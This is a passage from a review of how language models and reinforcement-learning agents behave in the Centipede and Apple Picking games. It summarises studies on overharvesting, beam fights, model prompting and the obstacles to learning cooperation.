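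The researchers did not train the models on the game. They described the rules in a prompt and asked for a single choice at each move, with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off. For each later move, they wrote in the prompt that both players had passed so far, so the models never played against one another. The models' training text may have included material about the Centipede game, but the models had no chance to learn from the results of their choices.

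The pot starts at 40 points and grows by 40 with each Pass. The player who takes gets three-quarters of it. If nobody takes, each player gets nothing in one version and 140 points in the other. Because the pot grows by a fixed amount instead of doubling, passing becomes riskier as the game goes on. A player who cares only about points should pass at move 1 if the chance that the other will take next is below 86 per cent. This limit falls to 67 per cent at move 2, 55 per cent at move 3 and 46 per cent at move 4. At moves 5 and 6, taking is better whatever the other player does.

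#### What the models chose

The differences between models were larger than the difference any one model showed between the two versions. GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemma 4 and the smaller Qwen3.5 almost always took at most moves. GPT-5.4 always took from move 3 onwards. GPT-5.4 Mini and Llama 3.3 were less likely to take at move 4, and also at move 6 when the alternative was an equal split.

GPT-5.1 was the most cooperative. In the version with an equal split, it passed even at move 6, where passing earned it 140 points instead of 180. In the other version, it became much more likely to take in the second half of the game. The researchers suggest that GPT-5.4 may have been less cooperative because OpenAI had reduced its models' tendency to please users, but they did not test this.

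The models also took a comprehension test of six questions about the payoffs. Five models had a success rate above 97 per cent on the whole test, while GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and the smaller Qwen3.5 were below 23 per cent. The two smaller OpenAI models almost always failed a question about how much the second player gets after passing at move 2 if the first player takes at move 3. A player needs to know this to judge the risk of passing, so we can learn little from these two models' choices about how they weigh that risk.

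#### Prompting with a concern for others

The researchers then repeated the experiment with descriptions of how much a player cares about others, based on human participants who had divided points between themselves and another person in six tasks. Such choices can be summarized as an angle called social value orientation. An angle of 0° means a person cares only about their own points, while 45° means they care equally about both players' points. In each prompt, the researchers gave the model one participant's choices and angle, and asked it either to act accordingly or to predict what that participant would do.

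The table compares two angles common among the participants, 8° (mostly selfish) and 37° (considerate). We calculated the probabilities of taking in the table from curves the researchers fitted to the combined results of all eight models.

| Move | Nothing at the end, 8° | Nothing at the end, 37° | Equal split, 8° | Equal split, 37° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 14% | 26% | 12% |
| 2 | 55% | 36% | 52% | 24% |
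| 3 | 74% | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| 4 | 64% | 58% | 54% | 39% |
| 5 | 85% | 76% | 75% | 44% |
| 6 | 90% | 93% | 54% | 33% |

A more considerate description made the models less likely to take at every move but one. The exception was the last move of the version that can end with nothing, where passing hurts both players. This suggests that the models did not simply treat "considerate" as an instruction to pass. In the version with an equal split, two players who followed these probabilities would reach the end in about 10 per cent of games at 37°, but in less than 1 per cent at 8°.

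The descriptions also brought the models closer to human play. On average, the gap between the models' and the participants' probabilities of taking fell by 25 per cent in the version that can end with nothing and by 36 per cent in the version with an equal split.

These results show how the models respond to a description, not whether they have social preferences of their own. Without a description, their answers to the point-dividing tasks changed with the wording of the prompt and the order of the options. GPT-5.4's answers, for example, went from selfish to considerate when the prompt asked it to predict a participant's choice instead of making its own. Across the eight models, the angles measured from these answers had no clear relationship with how long the models kept passing in the Centipede game.

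## What do learning agents do in the Apple Picking game?

Agents rewarded only for their own apples usually pick the orchard bare. In the best-known experiment, they later recovered, but mainly by knocking one another out of the game. In a newer version, selfish agents still had almost bare orchards at the end of training.

### Collapse and recovery in the original experiment

Perolat and colleagues trained twelve independent learners together on a large open map. Each was a deep Q-network with two layers of 32 units. The paper covers about 3,900 episodes, or nearly 4 million steps per agent, and divides them into three phases.

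| Phase | Episodes | Apples the group collects | State of the orchard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naivety | 1 to about 900 | Close to the highest level it ever reaches | Apples stay plentiful throughout |
| Tragedy | About 900 to 1,500 | Falls to less than half the starting level | Bare by about step 500 |
| Maturity | About 1,500 onwards | Rises to slightly above the starting level | Apples last the whole episode |

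At first the agents wander at random and eat any apples they bump into. They gradually learn to head for dense patches of apples. Firing the beam brings them no benefit, so they soon stop using it. Sustainability falls slowly during this phase and then drops sharply around episode 900.

By then every agent harvests as fast as it can, and the trees have no time to recover. At the low point, trained agents collect less than half as many apples as they did when they moved at random. In the third phase they start using the beam again, and the harvest rises.

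### Why better picking produces fewer apples

The cross of five apple trees from earlier shows how skill can hurt the group. Suppose every uneaten apple has the same chance of being eaten at each step, and this chance rises as the agents get better at finding fruit. Under the original regrowth rule, the expected harvest over a 1,000-step episode would be roughly as follows.

| Chance that a standing apple is eaten at each step | Apples harvested | What happens to the patch |
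|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 | Usually survives the episode |
| 2% | 18 | Lasts about 300 steps on average |
| 10% | 6 | Lasts just under 30 steps on average |

Agents that find apples ten times as quickly as clumsy agents harvest a fifth as many. They get the five apples that were there at the start and about one more. Clumsy agents do better because they accidentally leave apples unpicked, and those apples help new ones grow.

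Learning does not correct this, because each agent benefits from its own improvement. If eleven agents stay clumsy, the twelfth earns more by picking faster. Once all twelve have improved, the loss appears and no agent can restore the orchard by slowing down alone. By contrast, the agent that had a small orchard to itself earned steadily more as it learned.

### Why the recovery is not restraint

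The recovery begins when apples are scarce. Agents discover that hitting a rival with the beam lets them take the apples the rival would have taken. They gradually learn to fire when apples are more plentiful too, so peace falls while efficiency and sustainability rise.

Perolat and colleagues attribute this to the number of agents in play. Each hit removes an agent for 25 steps, so frequent fighting leaves fewer agents picking at any moment, and those left can pick freely with less risk of emptying the orchard. Cutting the average number in play from twelve to eight would take about 160 hits in a 1,000-step episode, or roughly one every six steps.

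The best evidence for this account is a second experiment, in which agents without the beam often ran out of apples before the end of the episode and had considerably lower final sustainability. If the original agents had simply learned to leave apples alone, removing the beam should have mattered much less. The beam may also have encouraged some restraint, since an agent that can drive others away has more reason to save apples for later, but that restraint would still depend on excluding others.

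The effect of the beam on other agents also changed during training. After 500 episodes, everyone earned less when one more agent gave up the beam, probably because an agent busy firing leaves more apples for the rest. After 3,000 episodes, when more than five agents had already given up the beam, an additional peaceful agent raised the earnings of those that still fired and lowered the earnings of the other peaceful agents.

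The exact numbers are somewhat uncertain. A reviewer of the paper by Perolat and colleagues asked how many training runs the main curves averaged over, and the published version does not include this number. The same reviewer thought the best number of agents without the beam looked like six, not the reported seven. The overall pattern of collapse and recovery matters more than the episode at which each phase began.

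### Territories and inequality

Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of the twelve agents to see whether an agent would protect apples it could keep for itself. That agent learned to hold a small part of the map and drive the others out. It collected more apples than they did and generally kept its own area well stocked, while the other eleven stripped the rest of the map.

The last-apple calculation predicts this for an agent that keeps everyone else away. Eleven agents were left with a ruined orchard, so the experiment does not show that the arrangement is good for the group.

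In another experiment, all twelve agents could use the beam, and walls divided the map into regions. The researchers compared four maps:

- each region had a single entrance;
- each region had a single entrance, and apples in one region grew closer together and so returned faster;
- each region had two additional entrances;
- the interior walls were gone.

The agents' earnings were more unequal on maps where regions were easier to guard. All the agents had the same abilities, so the inequality came from which one first learned to keep others out. That agent could take most of the rewards for a long time. The others eventually caught up on the basic single-entrance map, but never did on the map with one richer region. On the two maps that were harder to defend, an early lead gave no lasting advantage.

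The paper reports equality for these walled maps but does not report sustainability. The evidence that private territory protects the apples comes mainly from the experiment in which only one agent was armed, an advantage its rivals could not copy.

### Selfish agents in Commons Harvest

*SocialJax*, by Guo and colleagues, gives more recent results for seven agents in Commons Harvest. Each agent learned independently with PPO. The table shows the returns given earlier and the number of apples left on the map.

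| Version | Return, own reward | Return, common reward | Apples left, own reward | Apples left, common reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 67 | 420 | 0.9 | 23.7 |
| Closed | 71 | 338 | 1.7 | 17.6 |
| Partnership | 69 | 342 | 1.4 | 17.8 |

The selfish agents collected 16 to 21 per cent as much as the agents with a common reward, and they left almost nothing on the trees. Their scores were nearly the same on all three maps and varied by about 1 point or less between training runs. We would expect this if the agents ate the starting apples and little grew back.

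These agents showed no sign of the late recovery that Perolat and colleagues saw. Rooms with entrances did not help them much either, although one agent can defend a room in the Closed version. Agents with a common reward learned to save apples on the same map, so the apples were clearly worth protecting. An agent that kept a room to itself would have had much the same reason to save them.

The agents shared a single neural network, so none of them could learn to guard a room before the others did. This probably doesn't explain the result, because Guo and colleagues found essentially the same results when they trained agents with separate networks. The two studies differ in their learning algorithms, maps, regrowth rates and number of agents, and neither tests which difference matters. Selfish agents may therefore not always end up saving an orchard by fighting.

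Walls limited the damage a selfish agent could do among agents that had already learned to cooperate. In the Open version, a single selfish agent could ruin one patch after another. In the Closed version, it took more than one to do severe damage, because a lone selfish agent that had emptied one room still had to find its way into the other.

#### Which scores can be compared?

The fairest comparison is between own reward and common reward on the same map, because the agents then share the same rules and learning algorithm. Comparisons between maps are weaker because the layouts put different numbers of apples within reach. Agents with a return of 338 in Closed did not necessarily cooperate less well than those with 420 in Open.

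Guo and colleagues warn against comparing their scores with those in *Melting Pot 2.0*, because its developers did not release the code for their main algorithms and their agents saw images, while the agents in *SocialJax* see a grid of numbers. The scores of Perolat and colleagues are also a poor comparison, because their game had twelve agents and its apples regrew faster.

### Language models in OpenHarvest

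OpenHarvest, the version with hidden rules about what apples are worth, has no results yet for agents trained by reinforcement learning. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo and colleagues call it an open challenge to train agents that can adapt to these rules. They instead tested eight language models, each in teams of five copies of the same model.

The models received a written description of what they could see and chose one action at each step. They could not talk to one another, but each kept private notes, and a short list of lessons carried over between trials. Each model was told that only its own points counted. The experiment therefore tests how well models manage a shared orchard when asked to pursue their own score, and gives little evidence of what they would do for a user who asked them to be considerate.

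Each model played five trials in each of three randomly generated orchards. The table shows the results. The last column is an estimate, calculated by dividing the return by the average points per apple.

| Model | Points per agent in a trial | Points per apple | Apples eaten per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 13.5 | 0.84 | 16 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 10.2 | 0.73 | 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.3 | 0.69 | 13 |
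| GPT-6 Luna | 8.9 | 0.66 | 13 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 8.9 | 0.62 | 14 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 8.6 | 0.63 | 14 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8.4 | 0.61 | 14 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8.3 | 0.61 | 14 |

Guo and colleagues also ran a simple program that ate apples as fast as possible. Every model outscored it, but only Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol were clearly ahead. No team kept its orchard alive for a full trial.

Claude Opus 5.5, made by Anthropic, kept its orchard productive for much longer than the other models, but most of its lead came from choosing apples well. It ate about one-sixth more apples than the other models' average and earned nearly 30 per cent more points per apple. By the end, most models had learned a similar share of the apples' values. Claude Opus 5.5 used this knowledge more often, eating 72 per cent of its apples at the most valuable stage, compared with 35 to 52 per cent for the rest.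 A high score in OpenHarvest therefore only partly reflects restraint.

#### How the strongest model gave up on restraint

After its first trial, a Claude Opus 5.5 agent wrote itself the rule "Never take the last 3 of a patch," which matches the best policy for the cross of five trees. The team's orchards lasted longest in the second trial. From the third trial on, almost all the agents concluded that saving apples was not worthwhile because others would eat them, and one wrote, "eat the good ones before rivals do."

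Those rivals were copies of the same model, with the same instructions. The agents understood that leaving apples would help the orchard, but they did not trust one another to do it. This distrust resembles the fear that leads players to defect in the Stag Hunt. The agents' notes may not reveal everything that drove their choices, but the shorter orchard lifetimes are consistent with what they wrote.

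Trust was even harder to maintain in mixed teams. When Claude Opus 5.5 played alongside four other models, its return fell to about their level, and the orchard ran out as quickly as it did in the other models' own teams. It still chose the more valuable stages but stopped leaving apples to regrow. In one game, its agent used the beam against the worst overharvester, then noted that one or two hits had not stopped that player.

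These returns are comparable because the models played in the same orchards with the same instructions. With only three orchards per model, small differences such as 8.3 against 8.6 mean little. The returns are not comparable with those in *SocialJax*, which count whole apples over 1,000 steps, because OpenHarvest gives many apples less than a full point and stops after at most 400 steps.

### Hundreds of agents without an orchard

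Asking a language model to choose every step is slow and expensive, which keeps such groups small. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) avoided this by asking Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write a strategy once. Each model described its strategy in words and then turned it into a computer program that could play without further help.

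One of their three games is a common-pool resource with no map. In each of 20 rounds, every player chooses between restrained and intensive extraction. With *n* players and a stock of *S*, restraint earns *S*/(2*n*) and intensive extraction earns twice as much. If a fraction *f* of the players show restraint, the stock left after the round is

*S*′ = *Sf*/2.

It then grows to

*S*′ + 2*S*′(1 − *S*′/*k*),

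where *k* is the most the resource can hold. If everyone shows restraint, a full stock refills completely. If nobody does, it disappears for good after one round.

Between these extremes, a small stock shrinks from round to round unless more than two-thirds of the players hold back, because it can at most triple as it regrows. If three-quarters consistently hold back, the stock settles at about 44 per cent of its maximum.

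The formula also shows why large groups find it harder to cooperate. In a group of four that starts with a full stock, one player who extracts intensively reduces the next round's stock to 84 per cent. In a group of 64, the stock falls only to 99 per cent. The player doubles its immediate payoff in both cases, but the damage it causes is much harder to detect in the larger group.

#### Selfish and collective strategies

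Willis and colleagues had each language model write 512 programs that put the player first and 512 that put the group first, then played them in groups of 4 to 256. The group-first programs usually showed more restraint, but the result depended on the model. When every player used a group-first program, those from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini produced high joint payoffs at every group size. Those from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reached only about half of the possible range in groups of 64.

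The wording of the request also affected the programs. The researchers used four words for each attitude, including "collective", "altruistic" and "prosocial" for concern for the group. With all three models, the programs produced by "collective" in this game were more like the selfish programs than like those produced by the other three words.

They then simulated 512 users who could copy the model and attitude of another user who earned more. The table shows the results after 2,000 rounds of play and imitation, averaged over 100 simulations. A joint payoff of 0 per cent is the worst possible result for the group and 100 per cent the best.

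| Group size | Joint payoff | Users who asked for strategies that favour the group |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 91% | 56% |
| 64 | 15% | 19% |

Small groups did well even though nearly half the users had chosen selfish strategies. Most of these strategies came from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, whose selfish strategies worked well together in groups of four. In larger groups, users who copied whoever earned more drove the population towards strategies that ruined the resource. Willis and colleagues treat this as a warning about possible risks, because real users would not choose an assistant on payoff alone.

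The absence of a grid makes such large groups practical, but it removes much of what happens in the Apple Picking game. The players never have to learn how to find apples, so better picking cannot cause the group to collapse. Restraint is a labelled move, and every player draws on the same stock instead of on patches that can die one at a time. Players see only how many others held back in the last round. They cannot guard a territory or remove a rival, the two ways selfish agents kept apples on the trees in the original experiment.

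## Why is learning harder in the Apple Picking game than in the Centipede game?

Cooperation is harder to learn in the Apple Picking game because restraint takes many small movements, and overpicking causes damage that comes late and mostly affects others. But once agents have learned to cooperate, they may find it harder to keep cooperating in the Centipede game. DeepMind (2017), the AI laboratory where Leibo and colleagues worked, similarly distinguished the outcome of an interaction from the difficulty of learning to carry out a strategy. "Harder" can therefore refer to any of the tasks below.

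| Task | Centipede game | Apple Picking game |
|---|---|---|
| Acting competently | Choose between two moves | Find apples, walk to them and aim the beam |
| Finding the cooperative outcome | Pass a few times in a row | Leave enough apples in each patch for hundreds of steps |
| Keeping it | A selfish player gains by taking at the last move, and early taking spreads from there | Holding back can pay each agent if the others also hold back |

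The obstacles below matter most when several agents each learn from their own reward. Skill at harvesting is not the main obstacle in the Apple Picking game. A single agent learned to harvest a small orchard almost perfectly, and in *SocialJax*, agents with a common reward collected about six times as much as selfish agents on the same open map.

### Size and movement

A six-move Centipede game has six decision points. An orchard with 60 apple squares has 2⁶⁰ possible layouts of apples, or more than a billion billion, without counting the agents' positions. An agent with eight actions has 8¹⁰⁰⁰ possible action sequences in a 1,000-step episode, while each player in the six-move Centipede game has eight complete plans.

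These numbers make the problem look harder than it is. Regrowth depends only on nearby apples, and a patch of five trees has just 32 possible layouts of apples. A neural network that learns to leave three apples in one patch can apply the same rule in the next.

The greater difficulty is that agents in the Apple Picking game have to cooperate through a long sequence of movements, rather than by choosing an action labelled as cooperation. *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning* (2022) used Cleanup, a game that shares this feature, to check whether findings from the prisoner's dilemma still held when agents had to learn cooperation through movement.

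Movement also makes it harder to cooperate by accident. Suppose two agents stand beside the last apple in the cross of five trees, and each has a 5 per cent chance of leaving it uneaten at each step. Under the original regrowth rule, a new apple appears before either agent eats the old one about once in 10,000 attempts. Two Centipede players with the same chance of passing get past the second move once in 400 games. A random step away from an apple achieves little if the agent steps back a moment later, whereas a single random Pass is a complete act of cooperation.

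### A late and shared loss

Hughes and colleagues name two obstacles to cooperation in games such as Harvest. Agents have to coordinate their policies as a group, and each agent has to connect a short-term gain with a loss that comes much later. The second obstacle is credit assignment, or working out which earlier actions caused a later reward or loss.

Suppose that when an agent eats the last apple in a patch, the group loses ten apples, all of them 200 steps later. With a discount factor of 0.99, each lost apple counts for 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13, when the agent makes its choice. If seven agents would have shared the ten apples equally, the agent's own discounted loss is about 0.19 of an apple, less than the one apple it gains by eating now. An agent alone in the orchard would have a discounted loss of about 1.34 apples, so it should leave the apple.

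An agent that discounts this steeply gains by eating the apple even if it understands the consequences, so this example involves incentives as well as learning. With a discount factor of 0.999, the agent's share of the loss rises to about 1.17 apples, which makes leaving the apple better by about 0.17 apples, provided the other agents leave it too. But the agent still has to detect this small advantage among results that vary for many other reasons.

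In the Apple Picking game, if the agent's later harvest has a standard deviation of 5 apples, the agent must try each option about 7,000 times before the difference between them is twice its standard error. In the four-move Centipede game, if Bob chooses by flipping a coin, Ann needs about eight tries to see that passing and then taking at move 3 beats taking at once. The standard deviation of 5 apples is an assumption, but any realistic amount of noise makes a small share of a distant loss hard to detect.

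The learning method can add to the delay. In basic Q-learning, information about a loss spreads back to earlier states one step at a time. It has to go back at most a few moves in the Centipede game, but it may have to pass through 200 states in the orchard, where the agent may rarely see the same sequence twice. Many programs speed this up by using rewards from several steps in each update, but this adds more of the randomness from those steps to the estimate.

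Giving all agents a common reward makes each of them bear the whole loss. But each agent's reward then depends on everything the others do, so an agent can receive a good reward without doing anything useful. Hughes and colleagues call this the lazy agent problem and consider simple group rewards ineffective because of it. The *SocialJax* results show that a common reward can still work well in Commons Harvest.

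Hughes and colleagues also gave agents an immediate penalty for earning more or less than others. They tested delayed versions of this penalty and concluded that its benefit came from better credit assignment. But the penalty changes what the agents are rewarded for as well as when they receive feedback, so comparing them with ordinary selfish agents does not isolate the effect of delay.

#### Random regrowth

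In the Centipede game, the same sequence of moves always produces the same payoffs. In the Apple Picking game, apples grow back at random, so an agent can show the same restraint twice and get different results. If everyone leaves the last apple in the cross alone for 100 steps, the chance that nothing grows back is about 2 per cent under the original rule and about 67 per cent in Commons Harvest, where regrowth is slower.

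An agent in Commons Harvest may leave the last apple uneaten and see no benefit for a long time. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* notes that a single remaining apple is enough for all the others to return eventually, but this can happen after the episode ends. Eating the apple always earns 1 point immediately.

### What the agents cannot see

Both Centipede players know how many times they have passed and what each would receive at every possible ending. An agent in the orchard sees only the area around it, which is a window of 15 by 15 squares in the version used by Hughes and colleagues. Two situations can look identical to an agent even though patches outside its view are full in one and bare in the other, and the best action may differ between them.

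*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) tested recurrent agents, whose neural networks carry information from one step to the next, with a partial view in Commons Harvest. They produced less than agents without this kind of memory, even though memory should help an agent by letting it remember patches it saw earlier. When the researchers doubled the training to 14 million frames, most of the learners barely improved and one collapsed into beam fights. Only a learner that could use the other agents' true rewards kept improving.

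Longer training was not enough for most of these agents. The experiment does not show how much of the difficulty came from the partial view, because a recurrent network is itself harder to train. A cleaner test would compare the same network with a partial view and with the whole map.

*Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022) used a version of Harvest that gave agents much more information. Each agent received, among other facts, the total number of apples, the number nearby and how many apples each agent had just eaten. The researchers chose these simpler observations to save computation. They also remove much of the uncertainty about what is happening elsewhere, so the results may not carry over to agents that see only part of a map.

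#### Damage without a culprit

In the Centipede game, a Take is visible and it is obvious who made it. Overpicking in the Apple Picking game is harder to recognise, because a harmless pick from a full patch uses the same movement as a harmful pick from a sparse one. Several agents may also cause the damage together. If five agents each take one apple from a patch of five, only the agent that took the last apple appears to have behaved worse than the others.

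This makes it hard to reward restraint or respond to overpicking, especially when all rivals look the same, as in the original commons game.

Because moves in the Centipede game are visible, a learner can tell exactly which move lowered its payoff. Visibility does not by itself protect cooperation, since a Take ends the game and the other player cannot respond unless the two players meet again.

### Other agents are learning too

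*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022), a study of learning algorithms in games, explains why non-stationarity matters for Q-learning. The algorithm would converge on the best response against opponents with fixed strategies, but it has no such guarantee when all the agents are learning.

In both games, agents have to adapt to others who are also learning. An agent in the Centipede game has only one partner to keep track of, but in the Apple Picking game its prospects depend on everyone who can reach its patch. As those agents become more skilled, the value of leaving apples uneaten changes. Suppose six other agents each have a 0.1 per cent chance of eating the last apple at each step. The apple then has an 86 per cent chance of surviving for 25 steps. If each agent becomes ten times as likely to eat it, that chance falls to 22 per cent. An agent that correctly learned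 early in training to leave the apple would now be relying on an outdated estimate of the apple's chance of survival.

*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) also lists the seven agents in Commons Harvest Open among the features that make coordination more complex. But larger groups can still succeed. In *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021) trained up to 64 agents in a simulated fishery, where each agent could observe only its own history. With a shared signal such as the date or time, the agents formed conventions about when to fish and reached sustainable harvests, so their ability to coordinate mattered more than their number.

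### Learning from a bare orchard

Overpicking also deprives agents of the experience that would teach them the value of restraint. Once the orchard is bare, no movement earns a reward. The orchard is full again at the start of the next episode, but agents that strip it quickly never see how many apples it could have produced later in the episode.

This may affect some learning methods more than others. In *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026) trained agents in Harvest with PPO and with deep Q-networks, rewarding each agent for its own apples. The PPO agents kept overpicking under a range of settings, even with prolonged training. The Q-network agents reproduced the recovery that Perolat and colleagues had reported, but needed far more steps to reach stable behaviour.

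A possible reason is that PPO learns from games played under its current policy or a very recent one. Once the agents overpick, nearly all their new data come from depleted orchards, and training on those data does little to correct the overpicking. A deep Q-network also trains on stored experience, including some from before the collapse. Caftory and colleagues suggest this explanation but do not test it separately, and the two methods differ in other ways.

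The store can also mislead agents, because alongside useful records of a full orchard it keeps old records of how rivals behaved when they were less skilled. The recovery in the original experiment also depended largely on agents removing one another with the beam. Besides failing to learn restraint, PPO agents may have failed to discover that strategy.

Agents may learn more from moderate scarcity than from abundance. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* reports that agents that copied how helpful others had been nearly depleted the apples in Harvest before recovering. Its explanation is that each agent affects the others more when apples are scarce, which gives the agents that copy others a clearer signal. But this requires some apples to remain.

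The Centipede game has a similar problem, since agents that take early stop seeing what happens later. *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2021) describes another case, in which a learner rarely cooperated after being exploited as training went on, so its estimate of the value of doing so improved very slowly. Agents in both games therefore miss evidence about cooperation, but in the Apple Picking game they must hold back for longer to get it.

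### Where the Centipede game is harder

In a one-off Centipede game with the usual payoffs, full cooperation is not an equilibrium for selfish players. Agents that keep passing may do so because they are exploring or because their estimates are wrong, in which case more accurate learning would make them cooperate less.

Selfish agents can have a reason to hold back when they share a lasting commons. In the earlier last-apple example, each of seven agents did best by leaving the apple if the patch was worth 14 apples and all the others left it too. Better learning could therefore help agents keep cooperating in the orchard, while it would eventually undermine passing in the Centipede game.

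*Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* found that a strategy called win-stay, lose-shift could be an equilibrium for two learners in that game if they gave enough weight to the future. A player using it repeats its last choice after a good result and switches after a bad one. Two such players can keep cooperating and recover from a single mistake. The learners in that study took turns updating, so each had a fixed opponent while it learned. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* notes that selfish learners in general rarely converge to the game's cooperative equilibria.

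Some versions of the orchard may have no such equilibrium. *Co-Learning Empirical Games and World Models* points out that each selfish agent gets only part of the benefit of regrowth, so equilibria tend to involve overpicking. A known final step creates another problem, because every agent gains by eating whatever remains shortly before the end, and an agent that expects this has a reason to start slightly earlier. Taking spreads in a similar way in the Centipede game, although an agent without a clock would find it hard to time this early eating.

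### A Stag Hunt where only the surroundings change

The closest controlled evidence on environment complexity comes from *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (Yasir, Howes and colleagues, 2024), which used a Stag Hunt with two agents, a stag and two plants on a 5 by 5 grid. Both agents could see the whole grid. An agent earned 2 points for reaching a plant and lost 1 for reaching the stag alone. If both agents reached the stag together, each earned 25. An episode ended once both agents had received a reward.

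The researchers kept these rewards the same and varied three features: whether the agents started in fixed or random places, whether the stag started in a fixed or random place, and whether the stag followed the nearest agent or wandered at random. They trained independent PPO agents five times in each of the eight resulting versions, for 4 million steps per run.

In five versions, the agents learned a mixture of hunting and foraging. In the other three, all of which had a wandering stag, they almost always foraged and rarely earned more than 4 points between them, compared with 50 for a successful hunt. Searching for better settings and training for twelve times as long made no difference.

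Yasir and colleagues then removed the reward for foraging in the three difficult versions and added a small penalty for each step. Once the agents had learned to hunt, the researchers restored the original rules and trained them for another 2 million steps. The agents still hunted often enough that pairs of them later averaged about 8 to 15 points each, depending on the version, compared with about 2 for pairs of foragers. The agents could therefore keep cooperating once they had learned how, even though they had been unable to learn it from scratch.

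#### What stopped the agents from hunting?

The payoffs alone do not explain the failure. Hunting earns more on average than foraging if the partner's chance of joining is above 3/26, or about 12 per cent. This is slightly less trust than a player needs in the four-move Centipede game. By the usual definition, hunting is also the risk-dominant choice in the simple payoff table, meaning the safer choice when a player is unsure what the other will do. Against a partner who hunts half the time, hunting averages 12 points and foraging earns 2. Yasir and colleagues, however, call foraging the risk-dominant equilibrium.

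The grid makes a successful hunt less likely at first. If the other agent is equally likely to be on any of the 25 squares, an agent that reaches the stag averages 0.04 points because it is usually alone, whereas a plant reliably gives 2 points. Agents probably learn to meet more easily when the stag follows the nearest agent than when it wanders, which requires better timing.

A further test suggests that the main problem was the difficulty of discovering a joint hunt, rather than separate interests or the risk of betrayal. Yasir and colleagues trained one program to control both agents and maximise their combined reward. It did badly in the same three versions, even though it had no independent partner that could betray it.

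The amount of randomness does not fully explain the results either. Agents learned to hunt when both the stag's starting place and its movement were random, but failed when only its movement was random. The study shows that the environment can prevent agents from learning to cooperate even when the rewards stay the same. It does not show that every added complication has this effect, and it did not include regrowth, long delays or partial views.

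### Exploration and shared policies

Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied exploration in a game without movement or apples. They arranged 900 agents on a grid, and each repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. All the agents shared one deep Q-network, which received only the latest choices of an agent and its neighbours. Weng and Lee varied the amount of exploration and the advantage of defecting, ran each setting 30 times, and measured cooperation after training had stopped.

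Cooperation fell as exploration or the advantage of defecting increased. With the payoffs fixed, more exploration also shrank the difference between the estimated values of cooperating and defecting to nearly zero. The estimates remained stable and the network had settled on a policy with little cooperation, so ordinary signs of successful training would not have revealed the problem.

Missing information seems to be part of the cause. Four cooperating neighbours may be cooperating stably at one stage of training and choosing randomly at another. When Weng and Lee gave the network both the agents' current rate of exploration and how far training had progressed, cooperation no longer fell as exploration increased. Giving it only one of these helped less reliably and sometimes made cooperation worse.

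The evidence against sharing a network is weaker. Weng and Lee divided the agents into ten random groups, each with its own network. The point at which cooperation collapsed became less sensitive to high exploration, but the groups cooperated much less overall. They defined collapse as cooperation below 55 per cent for the single network and below 15 per cent for the separate ones. Splitting the agents also gave each network less experience to learn from, so the two setups differed in more than the amount of sharing.

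Cooperation declined in much the same way with 900, 1,600 and 2,500 agents, probably because each agent still had four neighbours. The pattern of connections mattered more than the number of agents. In a small-world network, where a few links join distant parts of the population, cooperation stayed low at every level of exploration.

Weng and Lee's agents had to respond to their neighbours over many rounds to make cooperation worthwhile, and random choices made those responses harder to learn from. These results don't directly show how exploration affects the Centipede game, where random actions can keep passing worthwhile, or the Apple Picking game, where they can leave apples unpicked. Exploration can therefore support accidental cooperation in one setting and prevent deliberate cooperation in another.

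### No direct comparison yet

No published study appears to train the same learner on both the Centipede game and an Apple Picking game. *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* covers the prisoner's dilemma and Harvest. *In Trust We Survive* (2026) tests a learner in a grid world with shared resources and in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Neither includes the Centipede game. The claim that learning is harder in the Apple Picking game therefore depends on comparing separate studies with different agents, rewards and amounts of training.

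The closest work is by Chatterji and Acar, who trained pairs of independent PPO agents on a one-shot Stag Hunt, a Stag Hunt on a grid and the Centipede game. The table compares these agents' average training returns with those of agents pushed towards cooperation by a logical constraint.

| Game | Ordinary PPO agents | Agents with a constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Centipede | 42.4 | 100.5 |
| One-shot Stag Hunt | 2.0 | 5.0 |
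| Stag Hunt on a grid | 13.7 | 386.9 |

Ordinary agents chose to hunt only about 1 per cent of the time in the one-shot version, where they just had to choose between two labelled actions. Their low catch on the grid, 0.09 stags per episode compared with about 77 for constrained agents, is therefore not strong evidence that movement makes cooperation harder.

The incentives are a simpler explanation. In the one-shot Stag Hunt, hunting is better only if the partner hunts more than 60 per cent of the time, so it looks bad against a partner who acts at random. In Chatterji and Acar's Centipede game, passing is worthwhile if the partner passes more than a third of the time. Random early play therefore encourages cooperation in the Centipede game and discourages it in the Stag Hunt. Under their published Centipede rules, the last player also had no reason to take, which makes that game an easier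 test than usual.

### How to isolate each obstacle

To compare the games directly, researchers could train the same learner on both, then remove one obstacle to learning at a time from the Apple Picking game, changing the rest of the game as little as possible.

| Possible obstacle | Change to the orchard | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Use one patch instead of many identical patches | Agents per patch |
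| Movement | Let agents choose "pick" or "leave" while a program does the walking | Time needed for each pick |
| Delayed loss | Pay agents an advance on their own future harvest and deduct it later | Each agent's total discounted reward |
| Random regrowth | Make apples return after a fixed wait | Average rate of growth |
| Partial view | Show agents the whole map | The network and its memory |
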